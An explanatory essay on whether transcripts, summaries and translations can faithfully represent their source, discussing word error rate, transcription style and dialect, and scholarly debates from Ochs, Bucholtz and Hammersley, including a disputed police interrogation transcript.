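# Is faithful representation a coherent target for speech-to-text, summarization and translation models?

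## What the models do and what "faithful" could mean

A speech recognizer turns speech into a transcript, a summarizer turns a text (often such a transcript) into a shorter one, and a translation system turns words in one language into words in another. The input is called the *source* and the result is called the *output*. Users want the output to be *faithful*, which means that it represents the source without adding to, changing or distorting what the source conveys. Researchers disagree about how precisely this requirement can be defined and whether a model could meet it at all.

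Only speech-to-text changes the medium in the strict sense. It turns sound into writing, and ordinary writing doesn't record pitch, loudness or the length of a pause. Summarizing an article changes its length and translating a letter changes its language, but the result is still writing. Many products chain the tasks together, so a speech recognition mistake can end up in a summary.

All three kinds of model are in everyday use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of the US physicians who answered used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, 28% to summarize patients' charts, 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes, and 18% for translation. Probation officers in England and Wales record notes of meetings with a tool that the National Audit Office estimates could save 450,000 staff hours a year, Scottish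 Legal News' *England* reports. About one person in ten now gets news from a chatbot every week, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Of those users, 34% ask for summaries and 33% give translation into their preferred language as a reason. Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026) reports that more than a billion people a month ask Google for help with translation, for a total of around a trillion words a month.

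Users vary widely in how much they check a model's output. The Irish Courts Service is moving a transcription system into a small live pilot so that judges and staff can find a piece of testimony without replaying a five-hour sitting. It tells them to check anything they rely on against the audio, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). In British social work, where 85 local authorities used the same transcription tool in 2025, some workers spend a few minutes on review and others spend hours. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) lists errors that workers caught, from gibberish around names to false reports of suicidal ideation. A traveler who reads no Turkish cannot check a translation from Turkish this way, so for that reader the output replaces the source.

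### One utterance, five outputs

In a constructed example, a housing officer records an interview about a disputed lease, and at one point the tenant says, "I- I told him, um, I ain't never signed nothing." The three kinds of model might reasonably produce the following outputs from this remark.

| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | I- I told him, um, I ain't never signed nothing. |
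| Intended transcript, dialect kept | I told him I ain't never signed nothing. |
| Standardized transcript | I told him I never signed anything. |
| One-line summary | The tenant denies signing. |
| French translation | Je lui ai dit que je n'avais jamais rien signé. |

A *verbatim transcript* keeps fillers, repetitions, restarts and cut-off words, while an *intended transcript* keeps only the fluent message the speaker was producing. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) notes that a person who stutters wants the intended version when dictating an article, while a speech therapist looking for the words that set off the stutter needs the verbatim one. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) points out that developers mostly leave this choice implicit. They train recognizers on a mixture of both kinds of transcript without marking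 which is which, and the resulting model may write down one hesitation and drop the next.

The standardized transcript changes more than the intended one, because it replaces the speaker's grammar as well as removing disfluencies. The tenant said "Ain't never signed nothing" fluently, and in many dialects of English a second negative reinforces the first, so a wish to remove disfluencies gives no reason to change the phrase to "never signed anything". Definitions in the field do not always separate these two operations. Toyin and colleagues, for instance, describe the intended transcript as "the canonical form of the text with disfluencies removed", and a transcriber could read "canonical" as permission to correct the dialect too. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024), a study of transcripts of African American English, defines *transcription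 style* as the collection of decisions a transcriber makes wherever there are several reasonable ways to get from the audio to spelled words. The term covers both dropping "um" and replacing "ain't". The study adds that a transcriber may think of "cleaning up" as a favor to the speaker, but that some of these choices may misrepresent a person or a community.

The summary uses the word "tenant", which doesn't appear in the utterance and must have come from elsewhere in the recording. It also omits the man the tenant spoke to. Finally, the tenant reported a past denial, but the summary presents it as a current one. Most readers wouldn't object to that last change, though a lawyer might.

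The French version loses two features of the English, though the translator made no mistake in either place. "Lui" can mean "to him" or "to her", so a French reader can't tell whether the tenant told a man or a woman. The dialect is also lost, because standard French routinely puts *jamais* and *rien* ("never" and "nothing") in the same clause, so the double negative that marks the English as nonstandard is ordinary in French.

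Each step in such a series mostly removes information. *Automatic Transcription of English and German Qualitative Interviews* (Wollin-Giering, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) arranges the main types of research transcript by detail, from phonetic notation down to "gisted" transcripts. A researcher can in principle answer questions about content from a highly detailed transcript, but cannot do a full analysis of the language from a verbatim or gisted one. Recovering the lost detail requires the source. For example, Wagner and colleagues trained a model to put hesitations back into a clean transcript, and it needs the audio.

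### Scoring the standardized transcript

Developers usually score a recognizer by its *word error rate*, or WER. The scorer lines the output up against a *reference*, the human-made transcript that counts as correct for the purpose of the test, and counts the words that differ:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the reference

Punctuation and capitalization are normally removed before the words are counted. Repetitions and fillers can stay, as they do in the cleaning routine that Toyin and colleagues used. The verbatim reference then has ten words (I-, I, told, him, um, I, ain't, never, signed, nothing). Suppose a recognizer transcribes the tenant's words as "I told him I never signed anything."

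| Reference | Words in reference | Differences | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 10 | "I-", "um" and "ain't" deleted; "anything" for "nothing" | 4/10 = 40% |
| Intended, dialect kept | 8 | "ain't" deleted; "anything" for "nothing" | 2/8 = 25% |
| Standardized | 7 | none | 0% |

The recognizer has produced the same seven words each time, but it scores as useless or perfect depending only on what a human transcriber decided to write down beforehand. The effect also occurs with real speech. Wagner and colleagues attribute up to 60% of the WER reported on conversational benchmarks to mismatched transcription style. The Irish court system's testers found 585 word errors in more than 30,000 checked words and reported a WER of 2.2%, although 585 in 30,000 is just under 2%. We can't interpret such a rate without knowing whether the checkers counted a missing "um" or a corrected "ain't" as an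 error.

WER also gives every word the same weight. Kannewitz (2025), in *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Social Science Research*, illustrates this with the request "Find me flights to London". Writing "the" for "me" and writing "Lisbon" for "London" both produce a WER of 20%, though only the second error changes the destination. Similarly, a recognizer could render the tenant's sentence as "I- I told him, um, I have signed something", which preserves the stammer and the filler but turns a denial into an admission. Against the verbatim reference, this output has three errors ("have" for "ain't", a missing "never", "something" for "nothing"), for a WER of 30%. The standardized transcript gets the denial right but has a higher WER, 40%.

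So WER measures distance from a chosen reference. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to think that the reference keeps what matters in the source and that the errors WER counts are the ones that matter.

### Faithful and factual

An output is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not the source says it. An output can therefore be faithful without being factual, or factual without being faithful. Suppose the tenant did sign the lease. "I told him I never signed anything" is then a faithful transcript, even though its last four words state something false. "The tenant signed the lease" would be factual but badly unfaithful as a summary of this remark. "The tenant never signed" is neither factual nor faithful, because it is false and asserts outright a claim that the speaker only reported making.

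Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, an early study of automatic news summaries. One of their articles covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London but never gave the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but had no basis in the article. The same summary misnamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a summary that contradicts its source. The article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the agency rejected it.

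In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summarizer should be free to add true information that is not in its source. They favored allowing additions that are factual and improve the summary, because human writers make them too. A good sports report, for example, draws on knowledge of the game that the match itself does not supply. That seems right for sports reports, but it is much less attractive for the housing officer's file. A later reader of that file will want to know what the tenant said, and a true addition from another document would look like the tenant's own testimony.

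### Three questions that often run together

People who argue over whether a model can be faithful are often arguing about different things. One question is whether the source rules out some outputs. The tenant's remark does, because nobody who understood it could offer "I told him I signed it" as a transcript, a summary or the basis of a translation. Working definitions of a faithful summary rest on such exclusions. Under the judging instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. A source *entails* a claim if the source cannot be true unless the claim is also true.

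A separate question is whether the source permits only one acceptable output. The table of five outputs suggests that it does not, even within a single task, since three of the outputs are transcripts and each has a sensible use. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* also leave room for more than one output, because they permit stylistic paraphrase and any sentence can be paraphrased in many ways.

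Judges can disagree about whether an output is faithful even when the source settles the question. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article which mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary which credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A judge who knows that the jacket goes to the winner sees a paraphrase, while one who doesn't know this sees an addition. The paper traces such disagreements to guidelines that don't specify how much outside knowledge a judge may use. Judges would disagree about the word "tenant" in the same way if one had heard the whole interview and the other had only the single line, though they could settle it by playing the recording. Judges can also agree and be wrong, as they would if both took "ain't never signed nothing" to mean that the tenant had signed something.

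Here, a set of requirements is a *coherent target* if at least one output could meet all of them together. More than one output may do so. For example, "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four correct answers, but other answers, such as 15, are still wrong. Similarly, the fact that a recording has several good transcripts doesn't show that faithful transcription is an illusion, though people sometimes conclude that it does.

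A request is incoherent when its requirements exclude each other. No transcript can keep every "um" and also be clean, fluent prose, and no one-line summary can include everything in the original. A request for "a faithful transcript" that names no style is underspecified rather than incoherent. Several transcripts would satisfy it, and the client may dislike the one they get, but they can fix this by saying more about what the transcript should keep.

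## The view that every transcript takes a side

A transcriber asked for a verbatim transcript knows to keep every "um", but still has to decide how to spell a dialect, where to end a sentence and what to write when the recording is unclear. Linguists and sociologists have long argued that nobody can make these decisions neutrally. Bucholtz (2000) wrote in *The politics of transcription* that "all transcripts take sides", meaning that each one makes some interpretations easier to reach and favors some speakers over others.

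### Ochs on selection and layout

The argument goes back to Elinor Ochs, a linguist who studied how young children learn to talk. In a 1979 chapter, she called transcription "a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions". In *Transcription*, a review of the literature that followed, Davidson (2009) reported that no one had refuted her claim.

Ochs thought a selective transcript was more useful than one that included every glance and cough, which would be very hard to read. But she objected that researchers selected without connecting their choices to their research goals. As a result, other specialists in child language couldn't work out from a transcript what its maker had assumed about language.

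One of Ochs's examples is sound play, in which children pass the sounds of words back and forth with little regard for meaning. Suppose one child says "rabbit", another answers "wabbit" and the first replies "babbit". A transcriber who writes "rabbit" three times follows the ordinary rules of spelling but removes the evidence of play. talk-in-interaction's *Transcription as theory* (2008), a blog post on the chapter, quotes Ochs's concern about this problem. She had a case of sound play to report, but such cases were rare in the literature, and she couldn't tell whether children seldom played this way or transcribers had hidden the play by standardizing the spelling.

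That matters because sound play can be evidence of whether children respond to each other. The psychologist Jean Piaget had portrayed young children's conversations as collective monologues, in which each child talks without really answering the other. In *Coherency in Children's Discourse* (1975), Keenan (Ochs's earlier name) and Klein found that twin boys did respond to each other, in sound play as well as in talk about things. If every transcriber had corrected the spelling, this evidence against Piaget would have been much harder to find, and readers of the transcripts could not have noticed the loss.

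Layout can have a similar effect. Readers of English start at the left of the page, so in a transcript with one column per speaker, they tend to treat the left-hand speaker as the one who leads. Adults also tend to assume that the adult leads a conversation with a child. Ochs suggested putting the child in the left-hand column so that the first habit would counter the second.

A transcript set out like a play script, with one speaker to a line, has no place for the people who are listening. In *The Regarded Listener*, Johnson and Erickson (2022) tried to include them. They transcribed five kindergartners telling stories around a table, with time running across the page as in a musical score. Each child had four rows, for speech, head movement, gaze and the rest of the body. The transcript covers 130 seconds and is about 25 feet long. A transcript of an hour's talk would be nearly 700 feet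 long at that rate, and it would still omit anything its makers didn't think was relevant. The psychologist Elliot Mishler wrote of choices like these that "there is no way not to make such decisions".

### What conversation analysts write down

Conversation analysis, a branch of sociology founded by Harvey Sacks, studies how people organize ordinary talk. Its practitioners record far more than words, mostly in a notation that Gail Jefferson developed. Jefferson's *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction* applies it to a meeting on March 21, 1973 between President Nixon and his counsel, John Dean, during the Watergate scandal. In an earlier published transcript by the historian Stanley Kutler, Dean says "I [laughs] almost hate to learn some of these things." Part of Jefferson's version follows.

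| Speaker | Notation | Meaning of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon | ◦I don'noo◦ 'bout anything else exchhe[pt | Degree signs enclose quiet speech. The "hh" is breath inside the word "except", and the bracket shows where Dean starts talking over it. |
| Dean | [I don't either in I: ◦w'd (h)als(h)o hhate tuh learn | The colon marks a drawn-out sound. Each "(h)" is a burst of laughter or breath inside a word. |
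| Dean | ·hh·hh | Audible breaths in. |
| Nobody | (0.2) | A silence of two-tenths of a second. |

Jefferson says all this is worth writing down "because it's there", and adds that researchers can't know which details will matter until they have looked. Several matter here. Kutler's version ends Nixon's sentence at "anything else", but in Jefferson's he starts to say "except" and Dean cuts in on that word, so Nixon may have had more to tell. Jefferson suggests that Dean may have been stopping the president from telling him something he didn't want to know. She also hears Dean say he "would also" hate to learn these things, and thinks his laughter may have led the earlier transcriber to hear "almost".

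Another of Jefferson's examples is a group therapy session that Sacks had transcribed in 1964. Sacks has the therapist say "and your father", after which one patient asks another about his father. When Jefferson transcribed the tape in 1985, she thought the therapist might have said "it bothered". The context made this improbable, and she wrote that she wished she could "unhear" it. She printed both hearings anyway, because she did hear the second one and thought it would be irresponsible to leave it out. The second hearing also suggested that the patient may have asked about the other's father because he misheard the therapist.

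Critics object that spellings such as "tuh" make speakers look stupid. Jefferson replies that the spellings capture real variation, and that she applies them to the powerful too. Dean, an educated lawyer, pronounces "to" in three ways within a few sentences ("to", "tuh" and "dih"). But a reader can't always recover the sound from the spelling. Bucholtz notes that Jefferson once distinguished seven pronunciations of "of", among them "off" and "awf", without giving their phonetic values. Many Americans from the Midwest and West would read those two spellings with a vowel Jefferson probably didn't intend, so even this very detailed notation relies on the transcriber's accent.

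### What to transcribe and how to write it

In 1997 Judith Green, Maria Franquiz and Carol Dixon drew a distinction that Bucholtz builds on, between a transcriber's *interpretive* decisions about what is on the recording and *representational* decisions about how to write it. In the example of the tenant and the lease, the transcriber makes an interpretive decision when judging whether the tenant said "I told him" or "I told them". Once the transcriber has heard the word, choosing to write "nothing" or "nothin'" is representational. Bucholtz warns that the two often mix, as they do when a transcriber standardizes the tenant's "ain't never signed nothing".

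For representation Bucholtz describes two extremes. A *naturalized* transcript follows the conventions of writing, with full sentences and standard spelling, and readers easily forget that somebody had to convert speech into this form. A *denaturalized* transcript keeps the marks of speech, such as restarts, overlaps and pronunciations. The standardized version of the tenant's remark is naturalized, and Jefferson's transcripts are heavily denaturalized. (Some later researchers use almost the same pair of words the other way round, as Davidson points out, so it pays to check which sense an author has in mind.)

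Bucholtz doesn't treat the denaturalized style as more honest than the naturalized one. People rarely see ordinary speech written out in full, so a page of hesitations and respellings can make a competent speaker look strange or ignorant. A naturalized transcript avoids this, but correcting a dialect may imply that the original was inadequate.

Bucholtz's main example is a radio panel on race relations, broadcast after the 1992 Los Angeles uprising. A newspaper that sponsored the panel printed a transcript. One panelist, whom Bucholtz calls JM, spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. The newspaper changed his "police always messing with me" to "police are always messing with me" but kept his "ain't". JM had said both "it ain't going to go away" and, moments later, "It's not going to go away", and the newspaper printed the first. A copy editor told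 Bucholtz that the staff tried to turn "broken English" into the best English possible. Bucholtz infers that they were also keeping some flavor of the original, which made a doctoral candidate and future MacArthur fellow sound like a plain-talking man on the street.

The newspaper's cuts did more harm than its spelling. It dropped 67 lines from JM's turn, including his point that the verdict had most hurt elderly African Americans who had spent long lives working for justice. Without those lines, his remaining sentences seem disconnected. Bucholtz accepts that the editors were probably short of space. But JM built his argument by placing one topic next to another, with few linking phrases, so the cuts damaged it more than they would have damaged an argument whose connections were stated.

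Bucholtz finds the same unevenness among researchers. One study compared the "literate" style of two Standard English speakers with the "oral" style of a third person, who seems to have spoken African American Vernacular English. It transcribed the first two speakers with capitals and paragraph breaks, and the third in a single block without capitals. Much of the impression that the third speaker is less literate comes from this formatting.

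### The interrogation

Bucholtz's most serious case comes from a 1995 burglary prosecution in California. The defendant had confessed to the police on videotape. His public defender believed that the officer had coerced the confession and ignored the defendant's attempt to invoke his right to silence, and asked Bucholtz to compare the tape with the police transcript. The transcript came from a service that often worked for the local police.

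The man's fiancée was also in custody. When he was briefly alone in the room, he murmured that he would tell the whole story for "just one kiss". Bucholtz thought the officer had taken up this offer and that the evidence of it was missing from the police transcript. The two transcripts differ at these points.

| Moment | Police transcript | Bucholtz's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the man promises to tell everything | Client: "see you got to understand" | Officer: "See you got to understand" |
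| The next remark | Officer: (unintelligible) | Client: "Do me one favor, man, that's it." Officer: "Yeah?" |
| The officer's position | "I'm not going to make you deal with anybody" | "I'm not going to make a deal with anybody" |
| Return to the subject | Officer: "What's the (unintelligible)?" | Officer: "Now are we going to talk about it? The other part?" |
| The client's reply | (unintelligible) | "What are you guys going to do for me?" |
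| After the officer agrees to the kiss | (unintelligible) | Client: "Promise?" Officer: "Not before we talk." |

The transcripts attribute the opening remark, "you got to understand", to different speakers. The client is pleading if he says it, but if it comes from the officer, the officer is already helping to shape a bargain. The police transcriber also wrote the nonstandard "you got" when attributing the phrase to the client, but the standard "you've got" when the officer used it a few lines later. Anne Graffam Walker had found a similar pattern among court reporters, who standardized the speech of judges and attorneys but not that of ordinary witnesses.

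The client next asks for a favor and the officer shows interest, but the police transcript has only a gap here. In that transcript, the officer's line about a deal then seems to reassure the client that he won't have to face other people. In Bucholtz's transcript of the same line, the officer is bargaining, and says he won't make a deal "unless I know what I'm dealing with". When the officer later returns to the subject and the client asks for terms, the police transcript again marks the key words as unintelligible.

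The last difference matters most. In both transcripts, the client asks to give his fiancée a kiss, the officer answers "I'll do that for you," the client says "Huh?" and the officer replies "You've got my word." In the police transcript, this is a plain promise from a kind man. Bucholtz's transcript has "Not before we talk" just before the "Huh?", so the kiss depends on the client talking first. The client apparently doesn't catch this, and the officer avoids repeating the condition by saying "You've got my word."

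The public defender argued in a brief that the officer's conduct was coercive, and the court received a revised transcript. The district attorney won by arguing that the man had confessed freely, and the court convicted the man of burglary. When Bucholtz published the article, the man was serving life in prison under the California law that imposed life sentences for a third felony.

Bucholtz writes that the real-world consequences of transcription in this case are clear-cut, but they seem less clear to an outsider. The court had the revised transcript and still rejected the coercion argument. The judge may have preferred the police version of the words, or may have accepted Bucholtz's version and thought that a promised kiss didn't amount to coercion. The case shows how much can depend on a few disputed words, but not that the police transcript changed the verdict.

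### What Bucholtz concedes

Bucholtz says her own transcript isn't objective either. She was working for the defense and wanted to make sense of what the police transcriber had marked as unintelligible. She worked from a poor third-generation copy of the tape, and the only other person who confirmed what she heard was the public defender, who had every reason to agree. She also left some disputed passages as the police transcriber had written them, because they did the client no harm and she didn't want to distract the judge with detail. She calls that decision part of the "rhetoric of transcription", Mishler's phrase. She most regrets that she never asked the client what he had heard.

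She still gives reasons for preferring her version. The officer uses "you've got to understand" again in his later turns, which makes him the more likely speaker the first time. The police version of the line about a deal also fits badly with the rest of the conversation, because nothing explains why the officer would suddenly worry about whether the client must deal with other people. Both reasons are ordinary evidence about what somebody said, and a listener who hoped for a conviction could check them too.

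She is harder on one of her own earlier transcripts. *Variation in transcription* (Bucholtz 2007) reprints a quotation that she had published in 1998 as a "nerd manifesto". In it, a teenage girl called Fred declares that she and her friends are glad to be nerds, don't drink or take drugs, are smart and get good grades. Years later Bucholtz listened to the tape again. Fred had said those things in pieces, in response to Bucholtz's questions ("You're the nerds?"), and had hedged a lot. After the statement about good grades, she paused for 1.3 seconds and added "Mostly." The published version left out Bucholtz's turns and Fred's hedges, with no ellipses to mark the cuts. Bucholtz calls it "dangerously inaccurate", although she still thinks it supported the right conclusion about Fred.

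### One interview, two transcripts

The pull of a transcriber's assumptions is easiest to see when the same person transcribes the same recording twice. Skukauskaite (2012), in *Transparency in Transcribing*, did this with a 151-minute interview with Danutė, a veteran teacher of English in Lithuania. As a new graduate student, Skukauskaite listened to the Lithuanian and wrote it out directly in English, in ordinary sentences. This transcript runs to just under 16 pages. About two years later she transcribed the interview again in Lithuanian. This time she gave each short burst of meaning its own line, put the two speakers in separate columns and added notes on pace, pitch and pauses. The second transcript has 254 pages. (Much of that growth comes from the layout, so the page counts exaggerate how much more it contains.)

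The first transcript opens with the researcher asking Danutė to describe her work, followed by Danutė's answer. In the second, Danutė speaks first, saying "okay" in English. Before the researcher gets to her question, the two have to settle which language to use, and Danutė says that she is afraid now. Skukauskaite had assumed that interviewers ask and interviewees answer, and her first transcript seemed to confirm this because she had left out the part that didn't fit.

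The punctuation also added meaning that Danutė may not have intended. Skukauskaite put a full stop between "I always leaned toward humanities, just like my mom" and Danutė's remark about her ear for music, so the transcript reads as if Danutė took after her mother in her love of the humanities and not in her musical ear. Speech has no full stops, so a transcriber who writes in sentences has to make such choices, usually without noticing. Mishler remarked in 1984 that the differences between speech and print are so obvious that listing them can seem pedantic.

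The second transcript has its own slant. Following Ochs, Skukauskaite put Danutė in the left-hand column to shift the reader's sense of who was in charge. She warns that so much detail can also lead a researcher to study how people talk and lose track of what they are saying.

### The tape is a product too

All these researchers go back to the tape when they doubt a transcript. Ashmore and Reed question that habit in *Innocence and Nostalgia in Conversation Analysis* (2005, first published in 2000). They observe that conversation analysts describe transcripts as constructions but treat the tape as simply what happened. The handbooks cover transcription at length and recording only briefly, though somebody chose where to put the microphone and when to switch it on.

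Ashmore and Reed's best example is a phone call between two people, Jay and Dee, that two researchers recorded from different positions. One recording picks up Jay's voice better, and the other picks up Dee's. In the transcript of the first, Dee says what might be "yeah", but in the transcript of the second, Dee says "Okay", and sooner. At one point the first recording seems to contain Jay's "and" exactly where the second has the start of Dee's "Okay". Ashmore and Reed ask how anyone could decide between the two versions, since nobody can replay the call itself.

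They also argue that a transcript changes what people hear on a tape. Someone who plays the tape for the first time has to work out what there is to hear. People who return to it after a transcript exists already know what they are supposed to hear, and tend to hear it. So when a researcher checks a transcript against the recording, the transcript has usually already influenced what the researcher hears. The same would apply to a judge who played the interrogation tape after reading one of the two transcripts.

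The phone call example is less troubling than Ashmore and Reed suggest, because the recordings aren't equally good for every purpose. The one that picks up Dee more clearly is better evidence of what Dee said. The recordings may not settle whether Jay's "and" overlapped with Dee's "Okay", but very few uses of the call would depend on that. The argument shows that a recording is only a partial record of a call, but it gives no reason to think a recording is as malleable as a transcript.

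### Does it follow that no transcript is correct?

This literature contains three claims that are easy to confuse: that selection is unavoidable, that the selector's position shapes the selection, and that no transcript is correct.

Selection is clearly unavoidable. Johnson and Erickson needed 25 feet of paper to transcribe two minutes and still had to leave things out. The uneven treatment of Standard English and dialect speakers, along with Skukauskaite's first transcript, is also good evidence that a transcriber's position can shape the selection. The evidence is weaker for the universal claim that "all transcripts take sides", at least if taking sides means favoring somebody. Bucholtz picked her examples because they were contested. The causes she identifies also vary, from a lawyer's interests to an editor's shortage of space, and include her own rush to finish a conference paper at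 three in the morning. Writing "almost" rather than "would also" in the Nixon transcript doesn't obviously favor anyone, and may simply be a mishearing.

The claim that no transcript is correct goes further. Bucholtz comes close to it when she writes in 2000 that it may be impossible to agree that one version is ultimately "correct", and in 2007 that accuracy is an important goal but in the end an impossible one. (The sociologist Norman Denzin goes further still and denies that there are any original voices for a transcript to capture, which Hammersley (2010), in *Reproducing or constructing?*, disputes.)

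A transcript doesn't necessarily take a side just because it leaves something out. An incomplete transcript can be right about everything it contains. "I told him I ain't never signed nothing" omits the tenant's "um", but it doesn't mislead readers who know that the transcriber dropped the fillers. Omissions become distortions when readers don't know about them and would draw a different conclusion if they did, as with Fred's "manifesto". Bucholtz could have avoided much of the damage there by marking the cuts.

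The transcriber's position doesn't show that one transcript can never be more accurate than another, either. The public defender badly wanted the officer to have said "Not before we talk". That is a reason to check the wording with someone who has no stake in the case, but it has no bearing on whether the officer said it. Bucholtz herself argues for her version of the interrogation from the officer's habits of speech and the sense of the conversation, and she condemns her first transcript of Fred as inaccurate. Both judgments assume that some transcripts are more accurate than others.

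Bucholtz could reply that a listener's expectations also affect what counts as making sense. Someone who expects police officers to protect suspects might find the police version of the line about a deal perfectly coherent. She doubts that listening in groups solves the problem, because the listeners' theories and the social and political relations among them still shape the result. This is a serious point about unclear audio, where two careful listeners might never agree, but it applies only to particular stretches of a recording. In both transcripts of the interrogation, the client asks to give his fiancée a kiss and the officer gives his word.

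The view is most convincing about representation. No fact about the radio panel makes "gonna" the right spelling and "going to" the wrong one, and the two give readers different impressions. So there is often no single correct transcript, and a transcript that involves no choices is not a coherent target. But a transcriber can still aim to get the audible words right, attribute them to the right speakers and mark what is missing, and one transcript can do all three.

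Automatic transcripts also depend on human choices, even though Bucholtz tells fellow analysts that "We are not machines, but interpreters of texts". A speech recognizer has no stake in a burglary trial, but it learned from transcripts that people made, and Wagner and colleagues found that recognizers pick up an unmarked mixture of those transcripts' styles. Its developers also have to choose whether it should guess at an unclear word or leave a gap. The police transcriber made the same choice each time they wrote "unintelligible".

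Bucholtz asks transcribers to be responsible rather than neutral. They should state their choices and the limits of those choices, work from the tape as much as possible, and ask the speakers how they would transcribe the talk. She opposes a standard system because she thinks transcribers could use it to avoid responsibility for their choices. This is good advice for a researcher writing up an interview, but it is less help to a judge with two transcripts of the same interrogation, even if both transcribers have fully declared their interests. The judge still needs to know whether the officer said "Not before we talk", and someone has to play the tape to find out.

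## The view that a recording fixes what was said

Playing the tape helps the judge only if the tape can show what the officer said. Martyn Hammersley, who writes about research methods at the Open University, thinks recordings usually can. In his 2010 article, he accepts most of what Ochs, Mishler and Bucholtz noticed about the choices involved in transcription. But he argues that the words on a recording exist before anyone writes them down, so a transcriber can get them right or wrong.

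### Hammersley's argument

Hammersley lists nine decisions that transcribers and researchers have to make, including how much of a recording to transcribe, whether to show pronunciation, pauses and gestures, how to lay out the page and what to call the speakers. Labels such as "Teacher" and "Student" suggest that those roles matter most in the conversation and that nobody ever steps outside them. Many writers on transcription conclude that no stretch of recording has one correct transcript, and Hammersley thinks some have slid from there to the idea that transcribers create what they write down.

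He replies that a transcript contains two kinds of material. *Strict transcription* means writing down the words heard on the recording. *Description* covers the rest, such as the speaker's tone, what people are doing and the setting. He says there is "only one true way" to do strict transcription, leaving aside how to show pronunciation. He treats pronunciation as secondary because a transcriber has to recognize a word before deciding how to show its pronunciation.

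The same remark can have many true descriptions, because each description answers a question and people ask different questions. In the tenant's interview, a transcriber might add "(firmly)", "(looking at the lease)" or "(repeating an earlier denial)" after the same remark, and these could all be true. But "(looking at the lease)" would be false if the tenant was looking out of the window, whatever question it was meant to answer.

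Hammersley applies the same reasoning to the tape. Like Ashmore and Reed, he notes that somebody has to set up the recording, but he adds that once the machine is running, the sounds it picks up depend on what happens in the room, not on the researcher.

He argues that a listener can mishear a word only if the speaker said a different one. When Jefferson replaced "almost" with "would also" in John Dean's remark to Nixon, she was correcting a mistake, and the correction makes sense only if Dean's words didn't depend on what either transcriber heard. If "mishearing" just meant disagreeing with a later listener, as a skeptic could claim, a second hearing would never be better than the first, and there would be no reason to replay a tape.

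Hammersley also compares the transcriber with a novelist. Both rely on their knowledge of the language and of how people talk, but the novelist decides what a character says, while the transcriber has to find out what a person said and may have to revise a first guess. Calling both activities "construction" hides this difference.

Hammersley's last argument is against Denzin, who wrote in 1995 that "the worlds we study are created through the texts that we write". Denzin also held that "Every transcription is a re-telling", with no original voice behind it to recover. Hammersley answers that few beliefs are as basic to our lives as the belief that we can hear what other people say. Someone who gave it up would have little reason to believe anything else, including whatever led them to doubt transcripts.

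This works against Denzin if he meant that nobody can recover a speaker's words. He could have meant only that the same words take on a new meaning each time someone hears them. But that is a claim about interpretation, and Hammersley can accept much of it without giving up strict transcription.

### Where the distinction strains

Some of what Hammersley calls description, which is supposed to have many true versions, is as fixed as the words are. Hammersley counts "who is talking" as description, for example. A speaker can be labeled in many ways, but either the officer or the client said "you got to understand" in the interrogation that Bucholtz transcribed, and a transcript that names the wrong man is wrong. A silence also has one length in seconds, though people may disagree about whether it was significant.

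Cut-off words cause a different problem. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, quote a man who says "Go to their f- house". The recording contains an "f" sound but doesn't show which word he had started. A transcriber can keep the fragment in a verbatim transcript or drop it from a clean one. The speech recognizer they tested wrote "Go to have a house". Another speaker broke off twice, saying "I don't know- pop culture is-", and the recognizer joined the pieces into "I don't know what pop culture is". Both remarks can be transcribed faithfully in more than one way, but neither of the recognizer's versions is faithful.

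When people talk at once, each still says particular words. A transcriber with a separate microphone for each speaker can often recover them, and how to arrange them on the page is a question of layout. Deciding whose words belong in the transcript is harder. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven recognizers on recordings of one person reading aloud over background chatter. The recognizers missed many of the reader's words, and none transcribed the chatter. The scoring treated leaving out the chatter as correct, though those words were also on the recording.

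Laughter isn't made of words, so strict transcription doesn't cover it. Jefferson wanted transcribers to spell out its sounds. According to Hammersley, Ashmore and two colleagues objected that English already has plenty of words for kinds of laughing and crying, and that the sound alone doesn't show which kind it is, or even whether the person is laughing. Transcribers therefore have to describe laughter, which leaves them free to choose how. But a laugh in the middle of a word, like Dean's in "also", doesn't change which word it is.

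Spelling also complicates the idea that a recording has one true transcript. Hammersley concedes in a footnote that some languages have no written form and that spelling systems usually follow the dominant variety of a language, but he says what matters is whether the words can be spelled. Words in Arabic dialects can be, but there is no standard spelling, so two careful transcribers may write the same word differently. Mansoor and colleagues found that all eleven recognizers had word error rates between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic at their default settings, and they can't tell how much of this is due to spelling. They also found that Qwen3-ASR, a Chinese recognizer, wrote 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in the script used for Hindi, even with Urdu selected. Spoken Urdu and Hindi are close, so many of the words may have been right, but nearly all counted as errors. An Urdu reader would have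 good reason to complain about the script, even if the recognizer had identified the words correctly.

Hammersley's most important concession is that we recognize words partly by grasping what the speaker could be trying to say, rather than hearing sounds first and working out their meaning afterwards. Doing this takes knowledge of the culture as well as the language, so a transcript may seem to depend on the transcriber's assumptions after all.

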